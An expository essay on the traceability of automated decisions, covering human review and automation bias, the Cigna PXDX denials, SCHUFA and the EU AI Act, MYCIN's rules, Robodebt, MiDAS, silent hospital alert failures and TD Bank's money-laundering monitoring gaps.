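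A patient reads the explanation after the decision and wants to get the decision changed. The man who needs a spinal scan should be told that the rule requires six weeks, that his file shows four, and how to send the missing notes. Rule identifiers and software versions are of little use to him. He needs an explanation he can understand without medical training, whereas the FDA's test assumes a professional reader. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients can't use this exemption.

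The investigator may arrive months later, after someone has been harmed. She needs the same full record as in the digoxin case, including any rules that didn't fire, plus the message shown on the clinician's screen.

The FDA's fourth criterion mainly serves the clinician, and the duty to explain coverage denials mainly helps the patient and his doctor. Neither ensures that the investigator gets what she needs. The FDA's guidance recommends what to show a clinician but does not recommend keeping a copy, so a program could display an adequate explanation and leave no record of it. The hospital would have to save the message when the warning appears, along with the inputs and the program's version, because the program and the chart may both change later.

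## Does human review make a decision traceable?

Many rules on automated decisions rely on a person to check the machine's output. Suppose the lender that gave the nurse a score of 0.31 sends every refusal to a loan officer before it goes out. The officer opens the payroll file, sees that March pay is a third lower than February's, and phones the employer, who mentions the unpaid leave. She treats the case as an exception and approves the loan. The model couldn't have done this, because the leave wasn't among its sixty inputs. The nurse also has a named person whom she or a court can question.

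An officer's signature does not guarantee that a decision is traceable. If she confirms a refusal, the log may contain only "reviewed, K. Brandt, 14:02", which shows that someone using Brandt's account clicked a button at that time. The entry would be the same whether she spent twenty minutes on the file or confirmed forty refusals at once. Her review also makes the score no easier to trace, because the entry doesn't record how the model produced it.

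The record improves if Brandt writes down why she agreed. US lenders already rely on such reasons when a refusal under Regulation B rests on an officer's judgment. But her reasons are less reliable than MYCIN's printout of the rules it had run, because she has to work out what influenced her and may get it wrong.

### Do people know their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice when asked.

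In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight cues of this kind, the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") doubled from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they almost never cited the pairs to explain their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

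Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people don't observe the causes of their judgments. They infer them, using general theories about what would plausibly cause such a judgment. On this account, people give the right reason when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and the wrong one otherwise. The paper openly admits that its authors chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (Their own predictions about what would influence people turned out no more accurate than the participants' reports.)

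Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked for the reasons for choosing it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, and at most 26% including those they reported later. The rest of the time, they mostly explained the choice they hadn't made as confidently and in as much detail as their real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

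Choosing a face has no consequences, so people may pay less attention than a loan officer would. The result also depends on how the interviewer questions participants. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment, but for one of the swapped choices they kept the photograph face down while an interviewer helped the participant recall, step by step, how she had chosen. Participants then detected 80% of the swaps. The interview also gave them more time to remember the original face, so the method of questioning may not explain all of the improvement.

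*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed in nine attributes, such as size and kitchen quality for homes. They then reported how much each attribute had mattered, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Participants were also more accurate than outside observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they weren't simply inferring their reasons from their behaviour. They were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

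Brandt can therefore probably say, correctly, that income usually matters more to her than time in the job. But this describes her average habits, and the nurse wants to know about one decision. Brandt is less likely to notice that seeing 0.31 at the top of the screen changed how she read the payslip. People don't like to think that their reason was a number on the screen or the position of the stockings.

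### Following the machine's suggestion

Brandt may also be prone to automation bias, which the FDA thinks gets worse when decisions are urgent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

Researchers test human reviewers by giving them some wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of invented breast-imaging cases, each with a right or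 wrong estimate of the cancer risk. The figures below are the percentages of correct ratings in the first experiment and of correct recommendations, such as whether to do a biopsy, in the second.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists (2023) | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (2023) | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced radiologists (2023) | 82.3 | 45.5 |
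| Early-stage residents (2026) | 77.3 | 45.3 |
| Advanced residents (2026) | 90.7 | 89.3 |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected the advanced residents almost completely and the very experienced radiologists only partly. Each group of residents had only ten people, and they read text rather than images, so the advanced residents' result may not carry over to real scans. Both experiments also compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so the gaps overstate the harm done by wrong suggestions. Some of the 32-point drop among early-stage residents may come from losing good advice rather than following bad advice.

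The same caution applies to a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six fictitious cases. One group had access to error-free suggestions, while the other group's suggestions included deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, reported that the group given flawed suggestions had diagnostic scores about 14 percentage points lower. The course evidently didn't fully protect physicians from being misled, although the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

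Other studies have found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample, saw an AI estimate, and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the proportion was above 25%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. A review of earlier experiments, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counted nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. The effect was weak or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Many of the studies with strong effects paid online workers to judge things like whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had little reason to be careful.

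A randomised trial in real clinics also offers some reassurance. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, so the doctors don't seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, and their test would be unlikely to detect a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in fifty.

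### Whether explanations help

The evidence that explanations help people reject bad advice is mixed at best. They should help if the FDA's fourth criterion, which concerns reviewing the basis for a recommendation, works as intended.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. A deliberately biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The original report (Jabbour et al., 2023) gives a loss of 11.3 points without explanations. The explanations may have helped slightly, but the difference could be due to chance.

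*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written by a language model on laypeople and primary care physicians. The final results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians' accuracy held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation, but they didn't clearly benefit from the explanations. DHInsights reports that clinicians improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

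The most favourable recent trial is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In it, 101 US radiologists each assessed 20 cases, either without AI or with help from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 points higher than the group without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

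The study's figures only weakly support this conclusion. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning followed it 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the plain diagnosis followed it 25.0% or 30.6% of the time, depending on whether the brief accompanying text was correct. The step-by-step answers were also right more often to begin with (80% against 75%). When the researchers compared only cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning disappeared, though this left out many of the cases where AI help mattered most. A list of five possible diagnoses did the most harm, because radiologists followed its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

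Telling reviewers which suggestions to doubt may work better than explaining all of them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, which is a useful gain. But the traffic light is another machine output that someone has to trace, and a physician may follow a wrong green light as readily as a wrong diagnosis.

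### The Cigna denials

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. For each test or treatment, PXDX checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those for which Cigna considered it necessary. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a company doctor for denial. Former Cigna doctors said they signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month.

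Every denial had a named, licensed doctor responsible for it, so the record would have indicated that a qualified person had reviewed the claim. But the list of diagnoses had determined the outcome and the doctor hadn't read the file, so the list was probably a better guide to the reason for a denial than anything the doctor could have said. The only evidence that doctors hadn't read the files came from time records and former employees.

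Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PXDX was a simple way to check codes on common, low-cost procedures and pay doctors faster, and that it didn't use AI. It also pointed out that the review happened after treatment, so it didn't deny anyone care. These points matter, since a code check may not need a doctor at all. But the patient may still have to pay the bill, and a doctor's signature suggests that a doctor thought about the case.

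Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. Cigna's plans left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had misread the plans by letting an algorithm make those decisions. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' account is true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did.

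### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow bad advice, override good advice, and don't reliably improve when they get explanations. He also thinks the policies do harm, because they let a government defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by saying a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the blame falls on a caseworker rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

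Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the proposal.

One reply is that oversight sometimes works. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault had caused the system to show some wrong scores, and staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. The staff were experienced and could see other information about the family, roughly as a loan officer can when the payroll file is open.

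Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that correcting errors is only one reason to involve a person in a decision. The person may also be there to give reasons, treat the applicant with dignity, slow the process down, or take responsibility. A reviewer who rarely catches errors might still do some of these jobs well. Crootof et al. agree with Green that lawmakers tend to add a human without asking what she is for, and they want laws to specify her role and give her the means to perform it.

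Neither reply defeats Green's demand for evidence. The hotline study is the kind of evidence he wants an agency to produce, but it covers only one office. A lender that wants to rely on Brandt to catch errors should be able to show how many she catches.

### When the score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR generally prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

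The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 concerned a woman whose bank refused her a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, supplied a poor score. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that the bank made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused consumer loans in almost all cases where the score was insufficient.

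If the Court had counted only the bank's refusal as a decision, the woman could have demanded an explanation only from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The Court wanted to close this gap, so the agency may now have to explain a score even when a human at the bank makes the final decision.

The judgment also makes it important to record how often officers depart from the score. If Brandt's office refuses 99% of applicants below a certain score, that suggests the score determines the outcome. But careful officers would also agree with a very good score most of the time, so the refusal rate isn't conclusive. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing what the officers would have decided without seeing the score.

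Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For credit scoring, Article 14 will apply from December 2027, the same date as the logging duty.

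Article 14 gives Brandt the power to disagree but doesn't require any record of how she used it. The Act's strictest rules on human review apply to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two people must generally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, and the log must identify them. But the log doesn't have to record what either of them looked at or why they agreed.

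### Designs that leave a usable record

A lender could get a much better record by hiding the score until the reviewer has made their own decision, as the system does with Brandt in the following illustration.

| Time | Entry |
|---|---|
| 13:41 | Brandt opens the application and the payroll file; the score is hidden |
| 13:52 | Brandt decides to approve: "March pay low because of unpaid leave, confirmed by employer" |
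| 13:53 | The system shows its score of 0.31 and recommends refusal |
| 13:55 | Brandt keeps her decision, selects "input not representative" and enters an income of €3,000 |

The record shows what she knew, what she concluded, and whether the score changed her mind. If she had switched to a refusal at 13:55, a reviewer would know to ask why. Her note may not fully explain her thinking, but she can't have written it to justify the machine's answer.

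Reasonable evidence supports having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's. Columbia DBMI reports that both laypeople and physicians in the dermatology study deferred to the AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In the pathology study, researchers could count the 38 cases in which the AI caused an error and the 29 in which it corrected one only because the pathologists had recorded initial estimates.

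Having reviewers write down their own view first doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised GPT-4, seeing its opinion either before or after writing their own. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they wrote first, compared with 75% without AI. The difference between the two orders could easily be chance, but on final diagnoses and next steps the AI-first group did significantly better, by 8.9 points. This makes sense, since the AI alone scored at least as well as either group, and deferring to a system that is usually right improves accuracy on average. Writing first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among clinicians who followed the instructions. A lender may decide that the extra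 time is worth it to learn whether its officers contribute anything.

Coded reasons for overrides, like the one Brandt selects at 13:55, let an organisation count and check disagreements. Nanji and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, found that clinicians had overridden about half of 157,000 medication alerts. They reviewed a sample of the overrides and judged 53% appropriate, with rates ranging from 12% for kidney function alerts to 92% for allergy alerts. A hospital could use such figures to find which alerts are useless and which ones clinicians wrongly ignore. But if reviewers must give a reason only when they disagree, agreeing is easier. It would be fairer to ask for a short reason in both cases, at least for a random sample.

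Time logs can reveal that a review didn't happen, as they did at Cigna. But a file can stay open while nobody reads it, so a long logged time doesn't prove that someone reviewed the case. Logging which documents the reviewer opened helps, although staff who know what is logged can open documents without reading them.

The remaining option is to have a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the score or the first officer's decision. Everett and colleagues' results support hiding the first opinion. When a language model had seen a clinician's three initial diagnoses, its supposedly independent answer included all three in 48% of cases, compared with only 3% when it hadn't seen them. Human reviewers may be less suggestible than a language model, but the face and stocking experiments give little reason to assume so.

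Two blind reviewers can still make the same mistake, especially if both rely on the false payroll file. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, the lender has to know the right answers in advance. Airports do something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into the X-ray scans their screeners check. The lender could mix 50 applications with known errors, such as a month of unpaid leave, into Brandt's usual work. If she finds 35 of them, the lender can estimate her detection rate at 70%, give or take about 13 points, and learn from the 15 she missed.

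## Where do rule-based systems fail to provide accountability?

A lender that finds its loan officers miss too many errors might leave more decisions to rules. Each refusal would then have a trace, but the rule behind it may be unlawful or have no recorded reason. The facts it used may be wrong, and the applicant may have no way to correct them. A rule that should have applied may have stopped working or may never have been written. The system may also have so many rules and alerts that staff can't follow them.

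### Rules without recorded reasons

One of MYCIN's rules prohibited prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. MYCIN could cite the rule, but nothing in the program gave the reason for it. Clancey explains the rule in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article. It depends on the medical fact that the drug collects in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and on the social fact that people don't want black teeth.

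Clancey found such gaps in MYCIN's rules when he tried to use them to teach medical students through a program called GUIDON. The rules left out the reasons behind them, and doctors often couldn't supply those reasons, or did so slowly and tentatively. Clancey concluded that experts skip these reasoning steps because they are the same for nearly every patient.

The reasoning steps missing from a trace matter when a patient is unusual. Suppose a rule advises against tetracycline for children under eight, but a six-year-old has a life-threatening infection that only tetracycline will treat. To weigh stained teeth against the child's life, the doctor needs to know the reason for the rule, and the trace shows only that the rule fired. The reason also helps people check the rule itself. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) gives the age limit as seven instead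 of eight. Nobody could tell from the rule alone which limit is right, but someone who knew about the teeth could look up when they finish developing.

An explanation of a rule has no obvious stopping point. Clancey points out that a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds, though most people are satisfied once they hear about the effect on teeth. He describes a program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis by relating each one to a step in the usual course of an infection. For a rule about alcoholism, it printed the explanation that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs.

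By 1993, Clancey thought he had been wrong to treat a justification as an objective statement of why a rule is correct. He preferred a "design rationale", which records what was wrong with the previous version in practice. For rule 12, a justification might say that people with debt payments above 40% of their income default more often. A design rationale might add that the limit used to be 45%, that too many borrowers between 40% and 45% defaulted, and that the branch managers objected to the change. The design rationale is more useful to a reviewer because it indicates what evidence would support changing the limit again. It can still be self-serving, and Clancey says that people can find any number of rationalisations for or against a rule.

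In cases like these, a reviewer can use the trace to find the right rule and perhaps its author, but the author may have left or may not remember the reason for the rule. Whoever adds a rule can prevent this by recording its reason and source at the time, for instance in the slots that Arden Syntax provides for a rule's purpose and citations.

### An unlawful rule: Robodebt

A rule can have a clear reason and still be unlawful. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to claim back welfare payments. The payments depended on what people earned in each fortnight, but the scheme estimated this from annual tax data:

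assumed income per fortnight = annual income ÷ 26

Suppose, with simplified figures, that a student can receive a benefit of $500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $200 a fortnight. She studies for half the tax year, earns nothing and claims the full benefit. Then she stops claiming and takes a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight, so she earns $26,000 for the year.

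| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights of study | 13 fortnights of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $0 | $2,000 |
| Benefit received | $500 | $0 |
| Earnings assumed by averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due on that assumption | $100 | Not claimed |
| Apparent overpayment | $400 | $0 |

The student owes nothing, but the calculation gives her a debt of $5,200 (13 × $400).

Averaging can also miss a real debt. Suppose another student claims $500 every fortnight and earns $400 in every second one without reporting it. She should have lost $100 in each of those 13 fortnights, so she owes $1,300. But her income averages $200 a fortnight, so the calculation produces no debt.

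Averaging works for people whose income is steady. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the Robodebt Royal Commission, wrote in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, were unlikely to have steady incomes. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he found from government data that almost nobody with an income on these payments had completely stable earnings.

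The method also had a legal flaw. To recover a past payment, the agency had to be satisfied that it had overpaid the person in that fortnight, and a lawyer quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, explains that an annual average can't establish this. In effect, recipients had to prove that they didn't owe the money. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) notes the Royal Commission's findings that the scheme produced inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

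Robodebt's calculation was easy to trace, since anyone with their payslips could check it by hand. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that numerous tribunal decisions struck down the use of averaging while the scheme continued. It was much harder to establish why officials had kept using it. The Royal Commission held 303 hours of hearings and received over 958,000 government documents, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It heard evidence that officials had ignored advice about whether the scheme was legal.

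Many of the recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern the approval of rules. The Commission recommended that a proposal for a new policy state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. It also recommended that departments record why they leave any legal advice in draft, bring significant tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials, and make the rules behind automated decisions available to independent experts.

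Mowbray, Chung and Greenleaf (2023), in *Applying the Rule of Law in Automated Decision Systems*, told the Commission that each part of a government program should correspond closely to a section of legislation, with a link to it, and that the public should be able to read the code. They argued that this would prevent errors like Robodebt. An official who had to cite a provision for dividing annual income by 26 would probably have struggled to find one that allowed it. But officials who ignore legal advice might also cite the wrong section, so the link helps most if outsiders can read it and challenge it. (Mowbray and colleagues develop software for writing such programs, which they use as their example.)

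### Wrong facts and missed appeals: MiDAS

The nurse could correct her income figure because she knew about it and could speak to someone at the lender. Many people accused of fraud by MiDAS, Michigan's unemployment insurance system, had neither advantage. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. According to Government Technology, it decided fraud cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015.

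In a lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, claimants said that when MiDAS found a mismatch between their records and their employers', it sent questionnaires to online accounts that many of them no longer used. They said it then found those who didn't reply guilty of fraud. On this account, an employer's typing mistake could lead to a fraud finding because the claimant never saw the questionnaire and so couldn't correct the mistake.

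Sources give two figures for MiDAS's error rate, both above 90%. A state review of some of the 53,633 fraud cases it flagged found that it was wrong 93% of the time (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The Associated Press (2017) specifies that this rate is for cases the computer decided. The state auditor's figure is 92%. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) explains that only 8% of appeals had affirmed the fraud finding. The agency acknowledged that it had falsely accused about 20,000 people.

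Both figures cover only some of the people MiDAS flagged. The 93% excludes about 28,000 findings made with some human involvement, which had a lower but still significant error rate. The 92% covers only people who appealed, who may have had stronger cases than those who didn't. But the auditor also found that in 2014 the agency hadn't properly notified people of the accusations, so some innocent people missed the deadline to appeal.

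The records helped investigators, since the state could review old cases and overturn the findings, but this came too late for many of the accused. A claimant can dispute a fact only if she knows the agency relied on it. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the auditor told the agency to explain its accusations better.

The remedy is a usable route of appeal. The notice should reach the person and state the disputed fact, where it came from and how to correct it. An agency shouldn't treat silence as proof of fraud, because it may only mean the letter went to the wrong address. It should also pause collection of the debt until it has decided the dispute, as the Robodebt commission recommended for Australia's welfare agency.

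A successful appeal must also correct every record that used the wrong fact. Michigan later required staff to review all fraud accusations. But Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes a woman who said the state's unemployment agency had cleared her of fraud. The agency was nonetheless taking nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for an alleged debt of almost $2,600.

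### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Someone whom MiDAS wrongly accused might eventually receive a letter or lose a tax refund, but a safety rule may stop firing without any sign. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated two such cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*.

One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, the hospital's internal code for amiodarone changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the rule. Patients already on the drug kept the old code, so their alerts continued, while new patients got the new code and no alerts. Because the alert applied only after a year of treatment, the change had no visible effect until late 2010. The number of alerts then declined slowly as patients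 who had started before the change stopped taking the drug. One of the researchers found the fault by chance in February 2013, when the alert failed during a demonstration, and the hospital fixed it the next day.

To estimate how many alerts were missing, the researchers fitted a line to the daily counts from before and after the fault, allowing for growth over time and for quieter weekends. They then compared the line's prediction with the actual count:

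missed alerts = expected − actual = 33,293 − 23,519 = 9,774

The number of patients affected is smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

The researchers then graphed the firing rates of all 201 active alerts and found that a reminder to test two-year-olds for lead had stopped in 2009 and resumed in 2011. Someone had added two conditions to the rule, one on the child's sex and one on smoking status, without specifying which values should match, so the conditions were always false and the rule could never fire. Over 850 days, the system failed to issue an estimated 176,708 alerts.

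The researchers needed the history of the rule because a trace of individual decisions couldn't have shown why these alerts were missing. The hospital's manual change log had no entry for the lead rule since 2006. Few people knew about the automatic log, and a software fault made it impossible to put its changes in order. The researchers eventually had the hospital restore backup tapes from before and after the alert stopped. They never found out why someone had added the conditions, though they suspect the person meant to edit another rule.

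The two faults call for slightly different remedies. A monitor that tracked daily firing rates would have caught the lead fault quickly, since the alerts stopped abruptly. It could easily have missed the amiodarone fault, because those alerts declined gradually. A test with an invented patient would work better for the amiodarone fault, but only if the patient's record used the new code. A test patient created in 2008 would still have had code 40, so the alert would have fired as usual.

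These faults probably aren't limited to one hospital. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, and 27 reported at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, while only six had found any by reviewing performance reports. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the results suggest that many hospitals rely on users to report faults.

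### Transactions that no rule tested: TD Bank

Working rules broke at Brigham and Women's, but large parts of TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, had no working rules to begin with. Banks look for money laundering with rules called scenarios, which raise an alert when, for example, deposits exceed a certain amount within a few days. An analyst then decides whether to report the activity to the government. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to failing to maintain an adequate programme against it. The penalties totalled $1.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*

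The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank admitted as part of its plea, describes three kinds of gap:

- **Missing rules.** The bank's automated system didn't test domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques or many other types of transaction. From January 2018 to April 2024, it left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, a total of $18.3 trillion.
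- **Rules that someone had switched off.** In about 2011, the bank took several scenarios for large cash transactions offline to adjust them. They stayed off until late 2022.
- **Rules that could hardly ever fire.** In 2020, the bank added the payment service Zelle to two scenarios designed for wire transfers. They flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days, but customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days.

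The $18.3 trillion is the value of the activity the bank didn't check, whether criminal or legitimate, and plenty of it was low-risk. But three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through the bank, and two of them made cash transactions worth hundreds of millions of dollars while the scenarios for monitoring cash were off.

Documents could also give the false impression that a rule existed. FinCEN, the US Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, says in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) that the bank's 2017 assessment correctly reported no monitoring of domestic electronic transfers. Later assessments wrongly said that the system covered them, because it covered a small number of international transfers and nobody had tested which types it included. The bank then told a regulator that it had historically considered the domestic transfers low-risk, but it couldn't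 find any documents to support this. The bank neither admits nor denies these details, but in the Statement of Facts it admits that it had rated the risk as medium since 2012, largely because it wasn't monitoring the transfers.

A trace of rule firings could not help here because no rule had fired. Investigators could still use the bank's ordinary transaction records to work out how much it had missed, and emails and meeting records to find out who knew. Employees had proposed rules for these transfers in 2012, 2019 and 2020, but managers turned them down or didn't act, while executives were trying to keep costs flat.

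A bank can look for such gaps by listing every type of transaction it handles with the rule that tests it, then running invented suspicious transactions of each type through the system. A test imitating Zelle fraud, which usually involves many small payments, would have shown that the two wire scenarios didn't detect it. A bank should also test transactions just below each threshold to see what the threshold misses. TD Bank did this for only one of its roughly 40 scenarios between 2018 and 2022. Anti-money-laundering law requires independent testing, but the model-risk guidance in SR 26-2 excludes rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them.

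Alerts also fail when the people who receive them don't read them carefully. In 2020, internal reports repeatedly highlighted one of the criminal networks for unusually large purchases of bank cheques. The executive who received them said she hadn't read them carefully because she assumed other executives were getting them too, but she was the only recipient.

### Too many rules and alerts

Adding rules closes gaps, but every new rule can interact with the existing ones. Suppose the nurse's lender adds rule 20 after her complaint. It runs before the other rules and, if an applicant has taken unpaid leave, adds their average pay from the three months before the leave as a second income figure. But the fraud team has also written rule 27, which makes the lender use the lower figure if two figures on file differ by more than 25%, so it can cancel the effect of rule 20.

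When the nurse applies again, rule 20 records her income as €3,000 alongside the €2,000 already on file, and the lender would normally use the newer figure. If the system tests her debt ratio first, she passes at 30%. If rule 27 fires first, her income goes back to €2,000, her ratio is 45%, and rule 12 refuses her again. The outcome depends on a priority setting that may be in neither rule, and each author could check their own rule and find nothing wrong.

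The trace helps in a case like this because it shows rule 27 reversing the effect of rule 20. Finding such conflicts before they affect anyone is much harder. The 201 alerts at Brigham and Women's form 20,100 pairs, and someone has to find the pairs in which the alerts are related, although most are not. The tests on past cases that Wu and colleagues require for rule changes should therefore also cover changes of priority, and one person should be responsible for the order of the rules.

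The order in which a system tries its rules may not reflect a decision. Clancey reports that MYCIN tried rules in the order its developers had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because someone had typed in rule 535 before rule 543. Some conditions also had a purpose that the rule didn't state. One rule tested whether the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. Its author included the age condition on the assumption that children aren't alcoholics, but a reader of the trace could easily mistake that condition for medical evidence.

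People can also receive more alerts than they can use. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts on average. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. These ranges reflect different hospitals and types of alert, so no single rate describes clinicians in general. A high override rate doesn't show that clinicians are careless, since many of the alerts may be useless.

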